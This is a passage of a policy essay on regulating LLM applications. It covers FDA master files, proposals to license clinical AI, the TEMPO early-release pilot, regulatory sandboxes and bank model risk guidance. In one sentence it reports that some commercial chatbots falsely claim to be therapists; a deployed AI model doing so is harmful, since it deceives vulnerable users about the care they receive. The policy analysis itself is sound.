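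US proposals concentrate even more on extreme risks. A 2026 executive order suggested voluntary federal review of some of the most powerful models before release, if they affect national security. Alon Bergman, a health economist who favours licensing medical AI, told Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute, that this review happens at the wrong level for medicine because the clinical risk comes from deployment.

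Members of Congress have also drafted three major bills on frontier models, the most capable ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would give a new Commerce Department regulator a role in evaluating models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. None has become law, and a model could satisfy such a regulator and still be poor at triage or at reading a contract.

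Because of these gaps, an application maker can't treat an existing model evaluation as evidence for its own product. The gaps aren't a reason to reject model-level testing, though, since developers could run many more medical, legal and financial tests than they do.

### Master files for foundation models

The FDA's idea of master files would let it use model-level evidence without treating that evidence as sufficient. A developer could voluntarily submit a master file, which the agency would keep confidential. With the developer's permission, the maker of a medical product could cite the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read the two together.

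In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this with an existing arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy them. But the FDA needs the recipe to assess drugs sold in the capsules, so the capsule maker can give it directly to the agency.

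Hall Render lists what a file on a foundation model might contain. It could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses it supports and the ways it is known to fail. It could also give health benchmark results, including results for different patient groups, and explain the model's safety guardrails. The developer might promise to announce updates, and might say whether it can supply logs for an investigation.

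A file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each product's maker would still have to show that the product is safe and effective for its intended users and setting. The comparison with a capsule is limited, because a capsule does much the same job in every drug, whereas one LLM might power both an insulin adviser and an appointment reminder. Reviewers could learn from the file that the model handles numbers badly, which would be important for the insulin adviser, but not whether the adviser's maker had added a reliable calculator.

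Confidentiality creates a further problem because the maker is responsible for the product but could cite a file it has never read. Reviewers might then know of a failure the maker did not know to test for. The EU's rule is better on this point because it requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models, although developers can still protect trade secrets.

The FDA's paper refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose", in a passage that Innolitics quotes. A developer that sells to every industry may earn little from medical devices, and a file would not give it an approval it could advertise. Promising to announce updates could slow its releases, and a written account of failures might later be used against it in a lawsuit. Innolitics thinks developers could still use such disclosure to attract customers who need FDA clearance. That could work if large health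 companies demanded it, but a start-up renting access to a model has little bargaining power.

### Licensing an AI system like a clinician

Other proposals borrow from how professions admit members. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra compare generative AI today with late nineteenth-century medicine, when patients faced quack remedies and doctors with very uneven training. According to Penn LDI's account of the paper, they argue that device rules suit a narrow tool from one manufacturer. With generative AI, one company may train the model, a second adapt it and a third add plug-ins.

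Under one licensing proposal, an AI system would first take "national board examinations" in defined competences. It would then work under supervision at accredited health systems, much like the residency US doctors complete after medical school. The resulting licence would specify which functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant narrower privileges or switch the system off. The developer would rerun updated benchmarks every year and report on clinical performance.

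In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel apply the idea to systems that work without human supervision. Their main reason is the shortage of doctors. Bergman argues that AI which assists clinicians can add only limited capacity, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see. Only systems that take over some of the work could close a gap of tens of thousands of doctors.

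Bergman describes how a model could be licensed to work at a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. The model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it might receive a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, and the model would hand over cases that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

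*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard want regulators to treat clinical generative AI as a new form of intelligence rather than a traditional device. They propose exams, supervision by expert clinicians and repeated certification, but do not regard the certification of doctors as a model to copy exactly. They call their plan an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. Google develops foundation models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments oversee them.

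In *Overcoming Regulatory Barriers to the Implementation of AI Agents in Healthcare* (2025), Oscar Freyer and colleagues treat licensing as a long-term option, in which AI agents would be trained and qualified like medical professionals. For the near term, they discuss wider use of enforcement discretion, under which a regulator accepts that something is a medical device but chooses not to apply some of the rules. In the medium term, regulators could offer voluntary alternative routes to market and adjust their oversight as data from real use comes in. Freyer and colleagues consider the medium-term routes the most effective and realistic, according to *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), TU Dresden's summary of the paper.

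The FDA's discussion paper cites Patel and Blumenthal, Bergman and colleagues, and Freyer and colleagues, but its own approach differs from theirs. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) likens benchmarking to a board exam and clinical confirmation to supervised practice. Yet the FDA would let makers choose the test elements that suit the product's intended use, whereas a future dermatologist can't skip the obstetrics questions on the USMLE.

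| Proposal | What the evaluators would examine | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | A generative AI system, for defined functions | Ideally a new federal digital board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards |
| Bergman and colleagues | An autonomous system, for a defined scope in one setting | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department |
| Patel and Blumenthal | A generative AI tool for clinical work | The FDA, or a national board run jointly by public and private bodies |
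| FDA | The finished product as its maker configures it | The FDA, under device law |

Bergman's licence is much narrower than the word suggests. It covers a limited set of tasks in one setting, and only after the system has worked there under supervision. Bergman also wants health systems to test any tool on their own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over to them. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof. Only the exam tests competence across medicine as a whole, so a supporter of staged testing could accept nearly all of the proposal.

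### What a passed exam implies

Exams work for human candidates partly because examiners can assume the candidates have abilities the exam doesn't test. Someone who answers questions about strokes correctly has also spent years in medical school and would notice if a patient started slurring their words. An LLM may know the same facts without the abilities that normally come with them. Its score is therefore good evidence of how well it will answer similar questions, but weaker evidence of how well it will do anything else.

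The USMLE illustrates the problem. It used to include Step 2 Clinical Skills, a test in which candidates examined actors playing patients, but the exam's sponsors suspended it in 2020 and ended it in 2021. None of the three remaining steps requires candidates to talk with a patient. This is less worrying for human doctors, because medical schools and residency programmes assess those skills separately. But a model could score above the median on every step without showing that it would ask a dizzy patient about a weak arm. Hua and colleagues found that models often failed to ask when they should.

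The exam would also screen out few of the best current systems. Nori and colleagues, in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), found that GPT-4 beat the USMLE passing score by more than 20 points on practice materials, and the leading models are now far stronger. Bergman's requirement is stricter than the requirement for people, who only have to pass. Even so, separating safe systems from unsafe ones would depend almost entirely on the supervised stage.

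A median also depends on who else took the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Newer models would do better, but a rule based on the median still has to specify which test-takers it refers to.

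The FDA may compare AI devices with "a median clinician in practice", a phrase quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. USMLE candidates are a different group, mostly medical students and doctors in training. A practising clinician may remember less biochemistry than they do but be much better at deciding which patient can wait, so the FDA's comparison is more useful for the urgent-care assistant.

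Supporters of licensing can answer some of these objections by pointing out that examiners can give a model thousands of cases, repeat each one and include emergencies that a trainee might never see. Examiners could also test for the missing abilities directly instead of inferring them from a score on an exam for people. Patel and Blumenthal allow for this by not copying medical certification exactly. But as examiners add tests of conversation, local routines and particular patients, their exam becomes more like a test of the finished application.

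Scale is a harder problem, because all copies of an AI system share the same blind spots, while one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. If a system handles 50,000 consultations a day and mishandles a particular symptom in one of every 500, 100 patients a day will get bad advice until someone notices. A pass mark that is acceptable for licensing a single doctor may be too low for a system that does the work of thousands.

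### Who bears the cost of losing a licence

The threat of losing a licence encourages doctors to be careful, because they would lose their livelihood and reputation with it. An AI system has no career to lose, so revoking its licence would instead hurt the companies that sell it and the clinics and patients that depend on it. The threat can still deter carelessness, but only if the company holding the licence would lose enough money and could have prevented the error.

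The company that makes an application may not be the one that develops its model. If an urgent-care assistant loses its licence because the developer's update made it less cautious, the maker loses its whole business, while the developer loses one customer. Licensing the model instead would give the developer more reason to care, but a suspension could then shut down thousands of products, including some that the fault did not affect.

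Regulators might hesitate to suspend a system that many people need. At Bergman's rural health centre, patients who lost the AI service could again have to wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours. A regulator would have to weigh that harm against the harm from the system's errors, and the developer would know this. The centre should therefore have a plan for human cover before it relies on the system.

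Besides revocation, Bressman and colleagues would let their digital boards put a system on probation or require a patch or extra guardrails. The boards would also publish a database of disciplined models. Disciplining a model has one advantage over disciplining a doctor, because a successful patch corrects every copy, whereas retraining one careless doctor does nothing for the others.

They would also tie liability to autonomy. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for riskier functions. As a system gained autonomy for less risky functions, liability would move to the developer. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on responsibility for misdiagnosis, similarly argues that liability should depend on how far a system works without meaningful human review. It criticises current US doctrine for burdening clinicians with errors they can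 do little to detect. Bressman's plan only partly answers that criticism, since clinicians would remain liable for the functions where a missed error does the most harm.

In an editorial on licensing, Rittenberg (2025) says it is unresolved who would be responsible for errors, and doubts that a licence could replace central regulation. Someone would still have to assess a model's particular potential for harm before anyone used it. Medical boards know how to license people, but it is unclear whether they could develop the expertise to license AI.

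### Who has the authority to license

In the US, states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical products, so a system that does a doctor's work doesn't clearly fall under either. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are concerned about the FDA's authority over such devices and about confusion among regulators.

The FDA has left the question of its authority open. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, while its ideas for oversight after sale may need new powers. This is plausible. The FDA already asks device makers for test results and clinical evidence, so calling the tests a competency assessment changes little. An expiring licence with compulsory re-examination would be a much bigger change.

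Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create the new office by law and make its certification binding on the states. Developers' fees would fund the office, and bodies that already accredit hospitals and medical training would help set the benchmarks. States would still regulate matters such as supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that some AI health companies also want a single national licence. A national licence would spare them from seeking approval in each state, so their support is weak evidence that it would protect patients.

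Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs, and two policy groups have written model bills for other states to adopt. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. A state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days, and systems could operate under a provisional licence for two years. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that drafts bills for conservative state legislators, covers AI clinical services ranging from informational to fully autonomous. Bressman warns that states should set clear standards themselves instead of letting developers write the terms. A 90-day limit would make setting those standards harder for a state with few people able to judge the evidence.

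*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies responded to the FDA's request for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the agency that its framework should reflect providers' experience using these tools in complicated clinical routines. That favours testing the finished product, because an exam of the model leaves those routines out. The Chamber also wants the FDA to exclude from the framework any software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

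This second request shows a legal obstacle to a general licence from the FDA. Such a licence would cover a system's overall competence, including tasks that are not medical device functions, but the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices," according to the agency's paper as quoted by Innolitics.

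## The case for early release with monitoring

Pre-release tests, whether of one product or of a model's general competence, end before most people start using the product. Supporters of early release would let a limited group use a product sooner, provided that its maker must measure what happens to them and a regulator can stop its use.

A study before release tests an application only under the conditions at that time. Suppose the maker of the urgent-care assistant runs a trial at three city clinics over the winter. By the time it has analysed the results, the LLM's developer may have released a new version, and the summer's patients may have heatstroke rather than flu. The FDA accepted part of this argument in 2025. Medical Device Network reports that the agency said tests on past cases and fixed benchmarks help to set a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in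 changing real conditions.

Delaying release can also harm patients. If the assistant would get 200 more people a year to hospital in time than the clinics' present arrangements do, a trial that holds it back for 18 months would mean 300 fewer people arrive in time. If the assistant is worse than the nurses, the delay prevents harm instead, and before any trial nobody knows which is true. The case for early release is therefore much stronger for a product that has already done well in tests that put nobody at risk.

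People who can't get a supervised product may turn to an unsupervised one. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of LLM users said they had used one for mental health. It also reports that an AI ethics researcher told FDA advisers that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Nobody is required to record the outcomes of those conversations. A product with a clinician on call and a duty to report harm is probably safer than an unsupervised one, even if the evidence for it is limited.

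Some failures appear only in wide use, because they are rare or take months to develop. Nurses who check every answer in the first week may stop once they trust the tool. Patients may learn which words get an earlier appointment and start using them.

An ordinary launch would also expose these failures, but nobody would be required to count them. The case for early release therefore depends on mandatory data collection and on limits that stay in place until the data come in.

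### How the FDA's TEMPO pilot works

The FDA is trying this approach in TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for digital health devices that it announced in December 2025. TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a new payment model in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition and ties them to measurable improvements in health. The FDA generally expects devices used in this care to have its authorisation, but TEMPO lets some makers supply a device without it while they gather evidence.

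The founding notice, the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), describes the process:

1. The maker sends a statement of interest that identifies the device, proposes an intended use and asks the FDA not to enforce certain legal requirements.
2. The FDA asks some of these makers for more information, such as safety data, a plan for reducing risks, performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a timetable for seeking authorisation.
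3. The FDA selects up to about ten makers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, more advanced ones, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety.
4. The agency exercises enforcement discretion. It may, for example, choose not to enforce the need for premarket authorisation or the rules for investigational devices.
5. ACCESS providers use the device with patients. The maker collects data and shares them with the FDA, with interim reports on adverse events, new risks and progress. The notice gives every six months as an example.
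6. The maker applies for authorisation using these data and any others the FDA needs. Taking part is no indication that the FDA will say yes.

To enter the pilot, a maker has to support only a "reasonable expectation" that its device could benefit patients, but the FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to them, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a Q&A page for makers, adds that a product still at the concept stage is a poor candidate and that the enforcement discretion doesn't cover sales outside ACCESS.

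The urgent-care assistant would not qualify for TEMPO because it deals with sudden illness rather than one of the listed chronic conditions, and a wrong answer could kill someone. At the program's launch, FDA officials described it as suitable for "low-acuity" problems such as prediabetes and back strain.

By September 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, which has room for about 40. It named Dexcom first, in July. Limbic, SonderMind and Cadence had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. All four must collect, monitor and report data on the use for which the FDA selected them. The last column of the table below gives the results that matter most for each product's purpose.

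| Company and product | Purpose | Generative AI | Results that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic, Unpacked | Talking therapy by phone for Medicare patients with depression or anxiety | Yes, a voice agent leads the sessions | Symptoms, safety and how patients use the service |
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Monitoring and tailored guidance on blood sugar and diet | The FDA mentions "AI insights" but doesn't call them generative | Blood sugar control and accuracy in screening for diabetes |
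| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | A phone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication | Not described as generative | Symptoms and safety |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helping doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure medication | Not described as generative | Blood pressure and harm from changes of dose |

In 2024, Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personal wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission.

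Limbic's product is the clearest test of early release for an LLM application. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. This early release still draws on prior evidence. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company had submitted more than 100 pages to the FDA, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies.

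The FDA also limits who can use these products. MedTech Dive reports that Unpacked is open only to English speakers with a telephone and is unsuitable for people with certain conditions. SonderMind's app excludes people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions protect patients, but the pilot will therefore provide little evidence of how either product performs for the people most at risk.

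The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. The pilot's data may not settle the question, because people often seek help for depression when they feel worst, and many would improve without treatment. Blood pressure also tends to fall back after an unusually high reading. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but the founding notice doesn't require a comparison group. A maker could create one by offering its device first at randomly chosen clinics and comparing them with the clinics still waiting.

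### Sandboxes in medicine, finance and law

TEMPO resembles a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme that lets people use a product under limits before it meets the full rules. Other schemes called sandboxes, or something similar, differ widely in what they require and in whether they relax any rules.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched AI Airlock in 2024. To enter, a company needs a novel product that could benefit patients and the National Health Service. The product must also raise a regulatory problem that is ready for testing. The first round included a Philips tool that drafts part of a radiology report; SmartGuideline, which uses an LLM to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines; and a service that monitors other companies' AI products across hospitals.

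In AI Airlock, companies and the MHRA use simulations and other tests to learn how AI medical devices should be tested. Taking part does not give a company approval, and it must still go through the normal process before it sells its device. AI Airlock is therefore a weak precedent for early release. Its main benefit is what the regulator learns, which could make later trials cheaper and better.

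In finance, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began AI Live Testing in 2025. Firms with an AI system that is close to use with real customers work with the FCA and a technical partner on how to measure its performance, what could go wrong and how to monitor it. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA doesn't certify the system, and the firm remains responsible for meeting existing rules throughout. A firm that completes the scheme can show that it discussed its evidence with the regulator, which is useful but much weaker than certification.

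In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The system covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

Doctronic had given the state a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure tablet. The 250 reviews are better evidence because doctors see the actual renewals. They still can't rule out uncommon errors, since 250 renewals without a mistake would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. The state also needs a rule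 for how many disagreements, and of what kind, would keep doctors in charge.

In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services from businesses other than traditional law firms, including software companies. The court's innovation office assesses the risk of each service before it starts, then collects data on three harms: clients get a poor legal result, fail to use their rights because of bad advice, or buy a service they didn't need. These are sensible measures for an LLM that drafts legal documents. But a client who loses a claim by missing a deadline may never learn that better advice would have saved it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of good advice.

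### Accepting more uncertainty before release

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release if it relies more on monitoring afterwards. Innolitics considers this the most important question in the paper. Covington reads it as a sign that the FDA may be open to moving some of the work from before release to after.

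Lenz is more sceptical. FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to answer some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. But FDA policy sometimes develops through individual decisions. Covington recalls that the agency accepted its first predetermined change control plans, which list future changes and their tests in advance, as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. TEMPO could set a similar precedent if its data lead to authorisations.

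The replies to the FDA show that the case for more monitoring depends heavily on what it would replace. Innolitics, which planned to comment, wants lighter testing before release in return for closer monitoring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would tie requirements to a product's safeguards, validation, performance evidence and controls after release. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber thus treats monitoring as one part of the evidence but does not endorse lighter testing in exchange for it. According to Vaidya, provider groups argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. These groups would therefore resist a deal that left hospitals to do the monitoring.

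Stakeholders outside the device industry told MedTech Dive that they also support more monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's focus on it because current standards are "looser than they should be". But people who want more monitoring do not necessarily want less testing before release, and the FDA should not count such comments as support for exchanging one for the other.

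Device makers were much less keen on new monitoring duties when the FDA consulted on them in 2025. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they considered existing controls sufficient. AdvaMed, a trade group, warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances.

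AdvaMed has a point about duplication, since a maker gains nothing by reporting the same fault through two systems. But if the FDA accepted both the 2026 argument for lighter testing and the 2025 argument against new monitoring, it would get less evidence both before and after release. Lighter testing is defensible only if the FDA makes it conditional on a monitoring plan written for that product, with consequences if the maker doesn't carry it out.

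The case for early release also depends on whether the uncertainty is about benefit or safety. If a tool for back pain is plainly safe but may help only a little, patients lose some time while the maker finds out. If nobody knows whether the urgent-care assistant misses strokes, the maker would find out through monitoring, by counting the patients whose strokes the assistant missed. TEMPO's rules reflect this difference by accepting doubt about benefit but excluding devices with a potential for serious risk.

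### What monitoring consists of

The FDA's paper lists three methods: repeated benchmarking, clinician review of samples, and checks for drift, a gradual change in a product's performance or users. Makers must also collect incident reports. Each method can miss problems that another would catch.

In repeated benchmarking, the maker reruns its pre-release tests and compares the scores with the original thresholds. Innolitics has proposed doing this every night, with synthetic cases written for each site, so that the maker can detect an unannounced change to the underlying model by morning. Because the cases stay similar, a sudden fall in the score suggests that the product has changed. But the benchmark will not show that real patients have started asking about a new illness.

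Independent clinicians can detect such changes by reading a sample of real conversations and marking the product's errors. If the urgent-care assistant serves 100,000 patients a year and misses 60 emergencies, a random 1% sample of 1,000 conversations would, more often than not, include none of the 60. Reviewers would do better to read mostly conversations in which a patient mentioned a warning sign and the assistant advised staying at home.

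Clinicians' time is expensive, so the FDA asks whether software could do part of the supervision. Innolitics suggests having people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using those labels to prepare an LLM that judges the rest. Under its earlier proposal, experts would have audited the judge, which would have had to get more than 95% of its grades accepted. That would save a lot of work, but a judge that got 5% of its grades wrong would make 500 mistakes in 10,000 reports. If only ten of those reports contained a dangerous error, the judge could easily miss some of them. An LLM judge is therefore more useful for choosing which reports clinicians read than for declaring a product safe.

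To detect drift, the maker tracks figures such as the age of users, the symptoms they mention and the share of patients the assistant sends to hospital. Suppose that share falls from 4% in May to 2% in June. If the benchmark score has fallen too, the product has probably changed. If the score has held steady, the patients may have changed, or the maker may have altered how the website directs people to the assistant. The monitoring plan should specify who investigates an alarm and how soon.

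Lenz explains that current US quality rules require a maker to verify a device again after release when its design changes, but that a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. The rules may need updating so that a fall in performance also triggers new tests.

Incident reports cover harm that other methods miss, but only if someone connects the harm to the product. A patient who has a stroke after the assistant advised rest may not mention that advice to the hospital, and the maker's records would show a conversation that ended normally. The maker therefore needs to follow up with patients or, with their permission, link conversations to hospital records. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association wrote to the FDA in December 2025 on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations, asking for better reporting of problems specific to AI,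 such as unstable algorithms.

### Consent, withdrawal and cost

Critics object that early release turns patients into research subjects without the usual protections. Clinical trials normally require review by an independent ethics board and a signed consent form that explains the risks and alternatives. Manufacturers in the FDA's TEMPO pilot may ask the agency not to enforce either requirement.

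Under ACCESS's own consent rule, providers must tell patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that specific data will go to the agency, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025). Supporters can add that a clinician supervises the care and that full research procedures might keep small providers out. Those are fair reasons for a short consent form, but it should still tell patients what other treatment they could have and that the FDA hasn't evaluated whether the device works.

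Another objection is that a maker has little reason to look hard for failures that could put its authorisation at risk. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies for updates. Medicare provides some independent checks in TEMPO. It monitors the results of ACCESS providers, publishes them with an adjustment for how ill the patients were, and can remove providers that fall short. These checks would reveal a clinic with poor results more readily than a device that harms one patient in 1,000. Paying for outcomes also gives providers a reason to prefer patients who are likely to improve, and the adjustment can only partly correct for this.

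Like a licence, a product is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. For example, in 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete a further trial. In 2019, the trial's results showed no benefit, but the drug kept its approval until 2023.

A device in the FDA's TEMPO pilot should be easier to stop, because it has no authorisation to revoke and only ACCESS patients can receive it. Yet ending Unpacked could interrupt therapy for people with depression. The FDA discusses a timetable with each maker instead of setting one deadline for all. A fixed expiry date would be safer, since the maker would have to show why the product should stay, and clinics could prepare other care.

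Early release also changes who pays for evidence. Innolitics complains that studies before release can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, whereas sales can cover the running cost of monitoring. But a company with disappointing sales may cut its monitoring while clinics still use the product. Owens considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but says this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals do much of their own checking, but a small clinic could hardly afford to.

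Under TEMPO, Medicare pays for the care during which makers gather their evidence, so the public bears part of the cost. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that ACCESS pays fairly low rates, based on the assumption that technology will make care cheaper. Low rates leave less money for clinicians to review conversations. A regulator could require each maker to set aside money for monitoring before the first patient uses its product, but this would restore some of the upfront cost that supporters of early release want to avoid.

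## The case for holding firms and professionals responsible: finance and law

Regulators license banks and lawyers, impose duties on them and punish breaches, but rarely require them to get permission before using a new tool. Supporters of this approach would extend it to LLM-based applications, so whoever deploys one would decide what evidence is enough and answer for the result.

A property lawyer who uses an LLM to check leases knows which clauses matter to the client and which mistakes would be expensive, whereas a regulator assessing the product for every lawyer in the country would not. The lawyer can also fit the checking to the job, reading every line of a £50 million contract but only skimming the summary of a routine meeting.

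Firms and professionals already have these duties, too. If a trainee overlooks a lease clause that lets the tenant leave early, the client can sue the firm, and in a serious case the regulator can strike off the supervising lawyer. The same applies if an LLM overlooks the clause. Supporters therefore argue that requiring approval for each product would delay useful tools and add little protection. It might even weaken responsibility, because a firm could blame the regulator that approved the tool.

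According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, banks already have procedures for testing before deployment, monitoring during use and planning for failure. They therefore disagree with supporters of staged testing mostly about who sets the pass mark and who sees the results.

A firm has the strongest incentive to test well when it bears the loss. A bank with a poor credit risk model loses its own money, but if its chatbot recommends an unsuitable investment, the customer loses money first.

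### How banks manage model risk

The banks' procedure is called model risk management. US regulators set it out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, written by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They had in mind models such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Banks usually work through five steps:

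1. **Inventory.** The bank lists every model it uses or is developing, with its purpose, owner and known limits.
2. **Tiering.** It ranks the models by how much damage an error could do. A model that prices every mortgage ranks far above one that predicts how much cash a branch needs.
3. **Validation.** People who did not build the model examine its design and data, and compare its predictions with what happened.
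4. **Approval.** A senior manager or committee decides whether staff may use the model, for what purpose and within what limits.
5. **Monitoring.** The bank tracks the model's performance and validates it again if it deteriorates or changes.

Validation depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model need the expertise to find its faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date, for example, would not be independent enough.

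Validators can compare a loan-default model's predictions with actual defaults. If the model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, validators can work out why and insist on a correction.

### The 2026 US guidance leaves out generative AI

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps most of the procedure, including effective challenge and validation that generally comes before first use. But the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it adds suitable controls. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

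A footnote then excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because both are new and changing quickly. The main definition also supports this exclusion, since it covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates", and a chatbot's explanation of a savings account is not one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

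Banks must still manage the risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the text as leaving LLMs under the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to all of a bank's activities. But an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that bankers are left to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves. Both are right, since a bank must still control an LLM but no longer has guidance on what a sound validation of one would include.

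Regulators have acknowledged the gap. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future". The agencies promised a public request for information about banks' use of generative AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it would gather opinions rather than set expectations.

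The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued in November for the agency's own examiners, partly filled the gap. After an executive order, the agency adopted "super intelligence" as its name for the technologies it used to call AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers uses from credit decisions to customer service.

The OCC suggests judging each use by the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets the system do and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can send payments may therefore pose more risk than an advanced LLM that only drafts internal documents. The FDA's grid for medical products is similar, combining a system's independence with the harm it could cause.

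Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might write down before deployment: what the system is and is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend the system. A bank might also test how it would detect a failure and keep serving customers without the system.

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its supervisory framework, which sets no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A careful bank can use the framework to predict an examiner's questions, but not to learn which answers are good enough.

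PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that AI had become a topic in routine bank examinations by June. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers. But a routine examination may come months after customers began using a product, so it is a weak substitute for a check before launch.

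### How the UK, Singapore and the EU differ

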